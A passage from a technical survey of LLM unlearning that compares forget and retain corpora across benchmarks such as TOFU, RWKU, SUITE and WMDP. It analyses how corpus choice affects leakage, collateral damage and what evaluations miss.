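| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Retraining the last layers only | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |

Retraining the last layers left less than a third as much leakage as gradient ascent on random emails, but almost the same amount on real emails with rare codes. A company that relied on the random test would greatly overestimate the advantage of retraining the last layers over gradient ascent for people with unusual details.

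Wei and colleagues report at least 20% more leakage for the rare groups in most combinations of method, attack, dataset and model. Much of the difference existed before unlearning, because the model had memorised the rare details more strongly. Gradient ascent removed a larger share of the leakage from the real rare emails (63%) than from the random ones (53%), but more remained because there was more to begin with. The larger Llama-2 model was an exception. Gradient ascent overshot on it, and the results were further from ideal on the random emails than on the rare ones.

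Wei and colleagues did not study who asks for deletion. People with unusual details may have more reason to ask because they are easier to identify, but this is conjecture. Requests more clearly differ from random samples of records, because each person asks to have their own records removed. In Xue's experiment with Wikipedia contributors, forget corpora selected by author gave different results from random ones of the same size.

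A few people with rare details barely affect the average leakage of a random forget set. Suppose 1 email in 100 has a rare code, and SCRUB leaves leakage of 0.321 on that email and 0.167 on the others. The average is then about 0.169, almost the same as without the rare email. Wei and colleagues therefore propose running all three tests and reporting the worst leakage and the worst loss of general ability. By that standard, they found that Langevin unlearning, which adds random noise during both training and unlearning, best balanced leakage and general ability. A company that has already trained its model in the ordinary way would have to retrain it to use that method.

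## Forget sets that do not match what the model knows

People who ask a company to make its model forget them usually can't see what the model knows. They might list their address and date of birth, when the model knows their address and an old court case but never learned their date of birth. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two such mismatches. A forget corpus can omit facts that the model knows, or include facts that it never learned.

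A company with full access to its training data can make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues point out that a forget set chosen for convenience can leave out records that contributed to the target knowledge. Tests on TOFU normally don't reveal this problem, because its forget set contains exactly the question-answer pairs from which the model learned about the fictitious authors.

### Omitted facts and facts never learned

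Kim and colleagues deliberately created both mismatches in TOFU. They chose 20 authors and split 15 question-answer pairs about each into three groups of five. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two of the groups and on every pair about the other 180 authors, leaving out the third group. In one run, they applied gradient ascent to a forget set of 100 pairs, made up of one of the two learned groups. In a separate run, they added the unseen group, for a total of 200 pairs. The table shows the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers.

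| | Known facts in the request | Known facts omitted from it | Facts about the other 180 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 60 steps, known facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| 60 steps, never-learned facts added | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

When the forget request contained only known facts, scores on the omitted facts about the same people fell from 0.996 to 0.624, barely more than scores on facts about authors who were not in the request. Most of the drop is therefore general damage. Without the other authors for comparison, forgetting five facts about a person would have seemed to partly erase five more. The experiment on Enron emails may have given this false impression, because it had no retain questions about people.

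Adding the never-learned facts lowered the figure for retained facts from 0.66 to 0.41 and barely improved forgetting. The gap between requested and retained facts shrank from 0.35 to 0.12, so most of the apparent forgetting in that run was also general damage to the model.

The harm looks much smaller in the model's written answers. Its ROUGE score on the retained authors was 0.64 after the request with only known facts and 0.61 after the longer request. A tester who reported only ROUGE would have concluded that the never-learned facts did little harm.

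### The gradient explanation

Kim and colleagues explain both results with gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a change to the model's weights would raise a loss fastest. Gradient ascent moves the weights by a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_F$, the gradient of the loss on the forget corpus $F$. To a first approximation, the loss on any other set $D$, with gradient $g_D$, then changes by

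$$\Delta L_D\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,\,g_D\rangle$$

The inner product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is large when the same changes to the weights would raise both losses, and near zero when the update has little effect on $D$.

In the run with only known facts, Kim and colleagues compared this quantity between the omitted and retained facts at every step. The difference stayed near zero, which fits the measured probabilities.

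Now suppose that a request contains $n_K$ known facts and $n_U$ facts that the model never learned. The gradient for the whole request is the average of the two groups' gradients, weighted by their sizes. The loss on the retained facts, $R$, therefore changes by

$$\Delta L_R\approx\eta\,\frac{n_K}{n_K+n_U}\langle g_K,\,g_R\rangle+\eta\,\frac{n_U}{n_K+n_U}\langle g_U,\,g_R\rangle$$

The first term is the damage from removing facts the model knows, and the second is the damage from trying to remove facts it never learned. The two groups were the same size in the experiment, so each term had a weight of one half. The inner product for the never-learned facts was far larger throughout, so they accounted for most of the predicted damage.

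Kim and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the gradients. In their view, a known fact gives the update a specific target, whereas a fact the model never learned does not, so the update disturbs general abilities instead. But an inner product also grows with the length of the gradients. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's score has magnitude $1-p$. This is 0.005 for a known fact to which the model assigns probability 0.995, and 0.9 for an answer to which it assigns probability 0.1. Unknown facts may therefore dominate the early updates just because their gradients are larger. NPO would not prevent this, because it initially gives every passage full weight, whether or not the model knew it.

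The experiment used a single method with no retain corpus, and each group had only five pairs per author. The request with never-learned facts was also twice as long, so its length may explain some of the damage. A request with ten known facts per author would have tested this. Kim and colleagues separately ran gradient ascent on all 400 original pairs about 20 authors, all of which the model had learned, and the retained figure fell to 0.33. That run may have taken more steps, but it shows that a long request can do as much harm without any unknown facts. The finding about omitted facts does not have this problem, because it compares two groups of facts within the same run.

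As with the shared facts in DUSK, whether the model should have forgotten the omitted facts depends on whether the request was to remove particular documents or everything about a person.

### Famous people with no forget corpus

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built the *RWKU* benchmark for unlearning requests that give only a person's name. They argue that developers can rarely find all the training text behind a fact, and that handing over private text for unlearning risks leaking it again. From a public list of famous people, they chose the 200 with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, so that most models would know about them.

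Many unlearning methods need a forget corpus, so Jin and colleagues used descriptions of each person written by the original model. For comparison, they also ran gradient ascent on text from each person's Wikipedia page. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model produced, averaged over 100 people unlearned one at a time.

| | Llama 3 8B: forget questions | Llama 3 8B: neighbour questions | Phi-3 Mini: forget questions | Phi-3 Mini: neighbour questions |
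|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| Wikipedia text | 41.4 | 68.1 | 42.2 | 54.6 |
| Model's own text | 41.9 | 79.0 | 21.6 | 50.2 |

On Llama 3, unlearning with Wikipedia pages and unlearning with the model's own text removed the same amount of target knowledge, but using the model's own text did about half as much damage to related knowledge. On Phi-3, using the model's own text removed three times as much and did somewhat more damage. Jin and colleagues suggest that a Wikipedia page contains much that is irrelevant to the person, while the model's own text is closer to what it has memorized.

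Self-written text did much less to hide what the model had been trained on. Llama 3's loss on passages about the target rose only from 227 to 259, so an attacker could still detect that the model had seen such material. Wikipedia text raised that loss to 1,641, but it also raised the loss on unrelated passages from 230 to 766. Self-written descriptions may therefore work better for a request to stop answering questions about someone than for a request to remove particular documents.

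The forget questions can also cover facts that a model does not know. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write extra questions from Wikipedia passages and kept only those that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Phi-3 scored just 51.8 on them before any unlearning, so many of the questions test whether it has forgotten answers it could not give.

RWKU's neighbour questions test whether knowledge close to the target survives. A model that forgets Stephen King should no longer know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Jin and colleagues took related subjects from the links on the target's Wikipedia page and filtered them by popularity and with GPT-4. The boundary between a target and its neighbours is not always so clear. King's page links to his wife, the novelist Tabitha King, and a question about her marriage is also about him. A model that answered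 it correctly would gain a point for preserving neighbouring knowledge while revealing something about the person it was supposed to forget.

Later papers use the benchmark differently. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearned the first ten people on the list together, using 801 of the benchmark's original passages as the forget corpus and passages about the next ten people as the retain corpus. Its "neighbour" questions are about those next ten people, who may have no connection to the targets. A high neighbour score here shows that the model kept knowledge it was trained to keep, which is easier than keeping knowledge about a target's colleagues or family. Jin and colleagues found that the model began to collapse when gradient ascent targeted 30 people at once, so results for one person at a time are also not comparable with results for groups.

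### Corpora written by language models

To make a model forget a whole field, a developer can ask a language model to write the forget corpus from the field's name. Zhu and colleagues, whose synthetic textbook worked better than excerpts from the Harry Potter novels, tested this approach on hazardous biology. They compared the resulting corpus with WMDP's collection of research papers, web text that GPT-4o-mini had selected as relevant, and a simple list of key facts written by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology exam after RMU (chance is 25%) and the average relative change on three general tests.

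| Forget corpus | Mistral 7B: exam | Mistral 7B: general tests | Llama 3 8B: exam | Llama 3 8B: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.5% | | 71.0% | |
| WMDP research papers | 30.9% | −5.2% | 27.8% | −4.2% |
| Synthetic textbook | 30.9% | −9.4% | 49.2% | +0.3% |
| Selected web text | 31.7% | −11.2% | 56.7% | −10.4% |
| List of key facts | 45.7% | −4.8% | 71.2% | +0.2% |

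On Mistral, the textbook lowered the exam score as much as the papers did but caused more damage elsewhere. On Llama 3, the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing after unlearning with the textbook, and the list of key facts had no effect. Zhu and colleagues chose the settings that best balanced forgetting against general ability, so the textbook might have removed more under harsher settings. Even so, testing only on Mistral would have suggested that a synthetic textbook can replace the experts' collection for removing hazardous biology.

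A forget set selected by people can still be poor. Zhu and colleagues tried a cybersecurity corpus that other researchers had scraped from a site about hacking contests and filtered by simple rules. Unlearning with RMU on this corpus brought Mistral's score on the cybersecurity exam close to chance, but its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 50% to under 5%. With the synthetic textbook, the exam score was slightly lower and the mathematics score hardly changed.

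More varied text seems to help for some topics. When GPT-4o-mini wrote chapters without first planning subtopics and reader levels, the text was more repetitive, and the combined score for forgetting and general ability fell for biology and Harry Potter but hardly changed for cybersecurity.

A model does not always unlearn best from a textbook it wrote itself, even though that text should be closest to what it knows. In tests with representation rerouting, Mistral did at least as well with its own textbooks as with GPT-4o-mini's, but Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity textbook than with GPT-4o-mini's. How well a model writes, or how readily it writes about dangerous subjects, may matter as much as how closely its text matches what the target model knows.

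Kim and colleagues try to get a closer match for individual people by questioning the model in detail. Their confession method, as they call it, works as follows:

1. Give the model only the person's name, five times, and ask for everything it remembers.
2. Have GPT-4o split the answers into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value.
3. Ask the model for missing details, such as the year of a book it has mentioned.
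4. Turn each fact into a question with an answer.
5. Ask the model each question five more times, and discard the pair if the new answers mostly contradict the first.

The procedure takes about four minutes per person. Kim and colleagues tested it on 20 TOFU authors, comparing the results with the 400 pairs used to teach the model about them. The alternatives were pairs that a pretrained language model generated from memory and pairs made in the style of RWKU. Many of the RWKU-style questions were broad, such as how an author's writing style had evolved.

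| Forget corpus | Pairs | Original facts it contains | Pairs that match an original fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from memory | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| RWKU style | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| Confession method | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

These percentages understate the confession method's coverage because the scoring required a single question-answer pair to contain everything in an original answer. For example, one original answer gives an author's name and his birthplace in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The method produced separate questions about the city and the country, but the scoring counted the fact as missing. More than half of the missed answers were partly covered in this way.

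More than half of the method's pairs match no original fact, and Kim and colleagues count these pairs as facts the model never learned. But the final check had kept only answers that the model gave fairly consistently. A model that always names the same wrong birthplace never learned a true fact, but it will still tell users the false one. Kim and colleagues allow for this when they describe the method, because they define knowledge there as what the model reliably says. When they count unknown facts, they instead define knowledge by what was in the training data.

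They then unlearned the authors with each corpus. The table gives the probability of correct answers, which was 0.99 for both groups of authors before unlearning.

| Forget corpus | Gradient ascent: forgotten authors | Gradient ascent: retained authors | Gradient difference: forgotten authors | Gradient difference: retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
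| Written from memory | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| RWKU style | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Confession method | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

With gradient ascent, the confession method's corpus preserved far more of the model's other knowledge than the other corpora did, including the original pairs, which match what the model knows perfectly. A good match is therefore not enough to prevent damage when nothing in the loss protects that other knowledge. With gradient difference, which also trains on a retain corpus, the three model-written corpora preserved about the same amount and differed mainly in how much of the target knowledge they removed. A poor match then leaves target facts in the model, and a tester who looked only at retain questions would miss them.

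The advantage almost disappeared on real people. For the first ten people in RWKU, the confession method and RWKU-style corpora gave scores within 0.007 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, after both gradient ascent and NPO. Only refusal training showed a large difference. The score on the direct forget questions fell to 0.37 instead of 0.53, but the score on the direct neighbour questions also fell, from 0.53 to 0.49. Even a bad corpus may work for famous people, since a model knows so much about them that most questions will concern something it has learned. The method would matter more for private individuals, but Kim and colleagues could test this only on invented examples.

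### Facts that follow from other facts

Even when a forget corpus contains the target fact, a user can sometimes work it out from other facts the model still knows. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has forgotten that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, a user can ask for those two facts and infer the forgotten one.

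Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned when it no longer follows from what the model still knows. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, and wrote 48 rules for deriving one relationship from others. A minimal set, for a given target fact, is a collection of facts whose removal blocks every derivation, with none to spare. There are usually several, since removing either Camila's husband or Wyatt's father would break the derivation above. Their score for an unlearning method is

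$$\mathrm{Recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

where $U$ contains the facts that the model actually forgot and $U^*$ ranges over the minimal sets. A separate accuracy score gives the share of all facts outside the best-matching minimal set that the model still knows.

One study tested gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods on four language models, removing one fact at a time for 55 facts. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. When recall was at least 0.8, the best accuracy was 0.77, so forgetting one fact also removed nearly a quarter of the others. Removing only the target fact did little damage, but removing it deeply, so that it can't be deduced from what the model still knows, can require deleting more than ten other facts.

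A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard. Blocking every derivation of the target requires forgetting at least one complete minimal set of facts, which gives a recall of 1. At any lower recall, the target still follows from the facts that remain.

The measured damage also depended on the type of retain question. In the two larger models, gradient ascent left accuracy above 0.8 on birthplaces, birth years and jobs but only about 0.6 on family relationships. A tester who asked only about jobs and birthplaces would have missed most of the damage.

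Facts about the real world rarely follow such strict rules. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore had OpenAI's o4-mini judge how strongly a target fact could be inferred from related facts that an unlearned model still accepted. They used 200 facts per model from a public database built largely on Wikipedia. One model was no longer confident that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to the company that owned the building, and the judge could infer the target fact from that link.

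In most of the tests, the effectiveness score was at least 20% lower when the judge could use related facts than when the score covered the target fact alone. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little because the methods had barely removed the target. In one test, the score fell by 83%, but only from 0.006 to 0.001. Other drops are more serious, such as the one from 0.70 to 0.53 for gradient difference on a Qwen model.

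Wei and colleagues also found that when a model kept more than 80% of its neighbouring knowledge, it kept most of the facts that supported the target. A model's score on benchmarks like RWKU rises with every neighbouring fact it keeps, so if some of those facts reveal the target, a method that removes them to block the inference loses points. Wei and colleagues avoid this by leaving the supporting facts they had identified out of their neighbour questions.

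One remedy is to add supporting facts to the forget corpus, but adding all of them can ruin a model. Wang and colleagues chose 100 facts about Harry Potter's world and searched for the chains of facts that supported each. On a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, NPO with every supporting fact in the forget corpus (639 examples) broke all the chains, but the model's agreement with its earlier answers on nearby facts and its score on a reasoning test both fell to zero. They then selected the least that had to be forgotten to break every chain they had found, favouring facts that the model held less confidently. With the resulting corpus of 232 examples, the score for broken chains was 0.70, compared with 0.57 when the corpus covered only the target facts, and agreement on nearby facts stayed at 0.90.

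Supporting facts also helped when Wang and colleagues compared corpora of equal size, so the larger corpus does not explain the whole gain. The table gives the results of that comparison, which used a Qwen model.

| | Broken chains: targets only | Broken chains: with supporting facts | Nearby facts: targets only | Nearby facts: with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
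| Gradient difference | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| NPO | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| SimNPO | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

When the corpus included supporting facts, every method also made the model lose more nearby knowledge, by 0.03 to 0.11. For gradient ascent, the loss was twice the gain.

Some improvement was almost certain, because the score measures whether the model still knows the supporting facts, and only one of the two corpora trained the model to forget them. It is more surprising that training on the targets alone scored so well, because in Kim and colleagues' experiment, forgetting some facts about an author had no special effect on the others. The Harry Potter targets were the facts with the most supporting chains, so some of them may have supported one another. The model also learned them in pretraining, where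 related facts may be more closely connected than the separately invented details of a TOFU author.

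## How near the retain set lies to the forgotten facts

A forget corpus gives examples of what to remove but doesn't define how far the removal should extend. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the 1986 space shuttle Challenger disaster, and the forget corpus contains questions such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A model could stop answering these questions because it has lost the facts about the disaster, or because it has lost everything about the shuttle. It could also stop because it has learned to react to the word "Challenger", or to any question that begins "How many seconds after". The table shows which questions each of these four models would get right.

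| Question | Lost the disaster | Lost the whole shuttle | Reacts to the word | Reacts to the question's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| When did the shuttle Challenger first fly? | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| How deep is the Challenger Deep, the ocean's deepest point? | right | right | wrong | right |
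| How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish? | right | right | right | wrong |
| When did Julius Caesar die? | right | right | right | right |

All four models would get a perfect score on a test made up of the top and bottom rows. Training has the same problem, because a retain corpus about Julius Caesar does not favor the first model over the others. The retain set therefore limits how far forgetting can spread. Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, their benchmark of real events, around this idea.

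### Questions at graded distances

SUITE covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and the legal guardianship of Britney Spears. Each topic has 25 facts, which a language model extracted and the researchers checked. Direct questions name the topic and ask for a detail, while reverse questions give the detail and ask for the topic. Indirect questions don't name the topic. For example, one asks how many seconds into its flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. The forget corpus contains direct and reverse questions, but indirect ones appear only in the test.

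Each question has 15 rewordings, and a fact counts as leaked if the model reveals it in response to any version. The leak rate can therefore reach 100% even if the model doesn't answer every question, because each fact only has to come out once in dozens of attempts.

The retain questions about related subjects fall into 16 tiers of closeness. For the Challenger topic, tier 0 covers the shuttle but not the disaster, tier 1 the loss of the shuttle Columbia, tier 3 Chernobyl, tier 10 the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and tier 15 the International Space Station. The retain corpus covers tiers 0 to 10 but uses different questions from the test, and tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test. Other questions have the same form as the forget questions (for example, questions about Usain Bolt), share a word with them (the Challenger Deep) or cover general knowledge.

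The order of the tiers is debatable. The Apollo 11 mission is in tier 14, which places it further from the Challenger disaster than a bridge collapse. A language model proposed the tiers and the researchers checked them. They suggest that a developer with a single model to unlearn could instead use that model to find the related subjects. The tiers also differ in difficulty. The original model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, correctly answered 33% of the Challenger questions in tiers 1 to 10 and 65% of those in tiers 11 to 15. A tester should therefore compare the unlearned model's score on each tier with the original model's score on the same tier, not with scores on other tiers.

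### One set of models under two tests

Two members of the team had helped build LKF, a test on lesser-known historical facts. Nearly all its forget questions about the Challenger are direct, and its retain questions are rewordings of those in the retain corpus. To compare LKF with SUITE on equal terms, Peleg and colleagues rebuilt LKF from SUITE's 25 direct questions and the retain questions in tiers 1 to 5. They trained models to unlearn the disaster with this smaller set, then graded the same models with both tests.

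PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model to refuse on the forget corpus and to match the original model's predictions on the retain corpus. JensUn++ is the team's improved version of JensUn. All figures are percentages.

| | Older test: facts leaked | Older test: retain score | SUITE: facts leaked | SUITE: tiers 1–5 | SUITE: tier 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
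| Original model | 92 | 27.7 | 100 | 36.0 | 44 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 44.9 | 16 | 13.6 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 76.5 | 96 | 20.8 | 16 |
| PDU | 12 | 46.4 | 92 | 24.0 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 26.1 | 100 | 37.6 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 26.9 | 12 | 36.0 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 24.1 | 4 | 32.0 | 0 |

RMU leaked 4% of the facts on direct questions, 80% once the test included indirect ones, and 100% on reverse questions. The model was probably reacting to the name "Challenger". When Peleg and colleagues gave it ten harmless questions containing that name, such as which company makes the car, it produced gibberish for all ten. When they wrote the word with a small "c", its answers were readable, though often wrong. RMU had in effect built a name filter into the weights, much like the text search that gets near-perfect results on TOFU. Indirect and reverse questions don't contain the name, so they didn't trigger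 the filter.

The original model could answer only 27.7% of the retain questions, so NPO's retain score of 76.5 largely reflects new answers learned from training on the retain corpus rather than preserved knowledge. On different questions from the same five tiers, NPO scored 20.8, compared with 36.0 for the original model. Retain questions that repeat the retain corpus measure what a model learned during unlearning as well as what it kept.

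The damage was worst in tier 0. The smaller training set contained nothing that distinguished the shuttle from its last flight, and after unlearning with four of the six methods, the model could no longer answer any of the 11 tier 0 questions it had originally answered correctly. Even the model trained with JensUn++ refused to give the year of the shuttle's first flight. On general knowledge, every method except gradient difference stayed within two points of the original model's 86%, so a tester who asked only those questions would have missed the loss.

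SUITE's leak rates probably overstate how much detail survives. Only two shuttles broke apart in flight, so a model can guess "Challenger" without knowing that it broke apart after 73 seconds. On this topic, the original model answered a reverse question for every fact, but answered a direct or indirect question for only 92% of facts. The averages across all four topics were 91% and 74%. A developer who wants to remove particular details might ignore such guesses, but one who wants the model to stop recognising the event would count them.

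### The same methods with two training sets

Peleg and colleagues then ran the methods on SUITE's own training set and graded all the models with SUITE.

| | Facts leaked: smaller training set | Facts leaked: SUITE training set | Retain score: smaller training set | Retain score: SUITE training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
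| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

The choice of training set reversed the order of NPO and PDU on both leakage and the retain questions. With the smaller training set, NPO leaked one more fact than PDU and scored one point higher on the retain questions. With SUITE's training set, NPO leaked six fewer facts but scored seven points lower.

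RMU leaked every fact either way. Even at the highest learning rate the researchers tried, it leaked 76% of the facts while the model's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing, so weak settings don't explain the leakage. UNDIAL removed every requested window in CleanSlate's test of recitation, but here it leaked all 25 facts at most of the settings tried. The setting that reduced leakage to 68% also ruined the model.

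Peleg and colleagues write that both forgetting and retention improve significantly for every method except RMU. But in their results, NPO's retain score fell by one point and RMU's rose by three.

The retain corpus accounts for only part of the drop in leakage. SUITE's training set also adds reverse questions to the forget corpus, and leakage fell most on those questions. NPO's leakage fell from 92% to 0% on reverse questions, but only from 28% to 12% on direct and indirect ones. PDU's fell from 92% to 24% on reverse questions and from 24% to 20% on the others. Pairing examples by format also mattered. In the SUITE runs, each retain example came with a forget example in the same format, such as fill-in-the-blank. Without this pairing, PDU leaked 72% of the facts instead of 36%, and gradient difference leaked 40% instead of 4%.

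The retain corpus explains more of the improvement in retain scores, but the settings also differed. Gradient difference gained 21 points at one-tenth the learning rate, which would do less damage on any data. The comparison is cleaner for PDU, which the team also ran on SUITE with the learning rate and loss weights from the earlier run. At those settings, its retain score rose from 39.5 to 43.5 and its leakage fell from 92% to 20%.

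Both comparisons cover one topic and one 3-billion-parameter model. The team also designed the winning method and tuned the methods on this topic. Its later experiments cover all four topics and two more models, but they all use SUITE's training set, so they don't show whether the effect of the training set holds for other topics and models.

### How the damage changes with distance

In one of those later experiments, the Llama model had to forget the four topics one after another. The table shows its scores at the end.

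| | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Gradient difference | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| JensUn | 25.3 | 38.2 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| PDU | 30.7 | 40.6 | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| JensUn++ | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

Every MMLU score is within a point of the original model's, but the methods lost between 12% and 61% of the tier 0 score. SUITE's own average can also hide this loss, because tier 0 has only 25 of the Challenger topic's retain questions, which number roughly 650 judging by the published scores.

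Beyond tier 0, the damage did not shrink steadily with distance. Gradient difference lowered the original score by 12% on tiers 1 to 10 but by 18% on tiers 11 to 15. The retain corpus may have protected the nearer tiers, the only ones it covered.

The format of the retain questions can matter as much as their distance. After a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model unlearned the same four topics with PDU, its score on SUITE's open general-knowledge questions fell from 89% to 44%. Its score on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU fell only from 79.8% to 78.5%.

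### Which retain corpus protects best

Researchers differ on what belongs in a retain corpus. Pal and colleagues describe it as typically unrelated to the target. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* combines text close to the target (other fictional authors for TOFU, harmless academic texts for WMDP) with general text.

In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) compared three kinds of retain corpus while keeping the forget corpus the same. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget ten famous people. One retain corpus contained questions about people in the same professions as those ten, and another contained questions about people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from theirs. The third contained questions about unrelated people, in the same form as the forget questions. For example, if the forget corpus included "When was J. K. Rowling born?",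 the third retain corpus might include "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

To measure similarity of form, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the edits needed to turn one question into the other:

$$\mathrm{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

Questions counted as having the same form as the forget questions if they scored at least 0.75 against them. Questions in the other two corpora scored at most 0.4, so no question was near the forget questions in both subject and form.

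Chang and Lee first unlearned without a retain corpus to see which questions' scores fell most. With the real people, scores fell most on the same-form questions under all four methods tested. Gradient ascent, for example, lowered scores by 51% on those questions and by 42–43% on the other two groups. Their TOFU figures do not show this pattern, although they report that it holds there too. On TOFU, gradient ascent lowered scores by 35% on same-form questions and 42% on the others, two refusal methods also did less damage to the same-form questions, and NPO damaged both groups equally. Each TOFU group had only 34 questions.

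They then added each retain corpus in turn, either by ordinary training or by training the model to match the original model's predictions. They adjusted the settings to keep the amount of forgetting similar. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the four methods, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Retain corpus | How the method used it | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
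| Original model, no unlearning | | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| None | | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Same profession | Ordinary training | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Linked people | Ordinary training | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Same form | Ordinary training | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Same profession | Matching predictions | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Linked people | Matching predictions | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Same form | Matching predictions | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

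On average, the same-form corpus protected best. It came first or tied for first in five of the six comparisons, and the linked-people corpus did slightly better only on questions about linked people. The corpora chosen by subject were often barely better than no corpus. But even with the best corpus, the model kept only about half its original score, and results differed between methods. With NPO and ordinary training, the same-form and linked-people corpora gave scores within 0.003 of each other, and the same-profession corpus protected same-form questions best.

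The form of the retain questions may matter because a method can lower its forget loss by suppressing answers to any kind of question that the forget corpus repeats, such as when somebody was born. Retain questions about other people's birthdays penalize this broad suppression, while questions about Rowling's colleagues in some other form do not.

Chang and Lee did not test general text, but SUITE provides a little evidence on it. Peleg and colleagues left out parts of the retain corpus in turn while unlearning with JensUn++. The overall retain score was 50.5 with everything included, 50.0 without general knowledge, 49.5 without the questions that share a word and 48.5 without those that share a form. These results agree with Chang and Lee's, but the largest difference is only about 13 questions out of 650. Peleg and colleagues did not try leaving out the nearest tiers, which would have tested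 the value of closeness in subject.

Chang and Lee's result is compatible with Li and colleagues' preference for general Wikipedia text over biology papers as retain data on WMDP. Training on a biology paper can restore part of the knowledge being removed, while Nelson Mandela's birthday reveals nothing about Rowling. The best available evidence favours retain examples that resemble the forget corpus in form but don't share its content, though this evidence comes mostly from short questions about people and may not apply to long documents.

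### Protecting nearby knowledge with distant text

How much knowledge near the target survives unlearning depends on how the method uses the retain corpus, as well as on what the corpus contains. For their WMDP experiments with RA², Ling and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain corpus and changed how the method used it.

Where RMU pushes activations on the forget corpus in a random direction, RA² moves them towards nearby activations from the retain corpus. It first summarises the latter as 5,000 reference points, called anchors. For each activation $u$ on the forget corpus, it then minimises

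$$\sum_{j}\alpha_j(u)\,\big(1-\cos(u,r_j)\big)$$

where $r_j$ is an anchor, and the weight $\alpha_j(u)$ is above zero only for the three anchors nearest to $u$. The loss is small when $u$ points in the same direction as those anchors. A second loss keeps the next layer's activations on the retain corpus close to the original model's.

The reasoning is that later layers can still work with an activation that resembles ordinary text. In one example, Ling and colleagues asked which pigment makes plants green. Models unlearned with RMU and with its adversarially trained version answered correctly, but produced fragments when the question followed an introduction mentioning biosecurity. The RA² model answered "chlorophyll" with and without the introduction.

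They also reversed the direction of the update, pushing activations away from the anchors, and left the rest of the method unchanged. The reversed version scored almost the same as the original on WMDP biology (29.5% versus 29.3%) and slightly higher on MMLU (57.1% versus 56.6%). But when a WMDP example came before each MMLU question, its accuracy was 24.0%, compared with 43.0% for the original. A tester with only the usual two scores would have had no reason to prefer the original, even though it better preserved nearby abilities.

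The original model lost only about two points when the same kind of example came first, so most of the loss in the unlearned models must come from the unlearning. RA² also lowered accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 72.9% to 66.6% on ordinary MMLU and from 73.0% to 50.6% on MMLU after a WMDP example.

How much the retain corpus covers seems to matter mainly near the material being forgotten. With 512 anchors instead of 5,000, MMLU accuracy stayed at 56.6%, but accuracy after a WMDP example fell from 43.0% to 37.7%.

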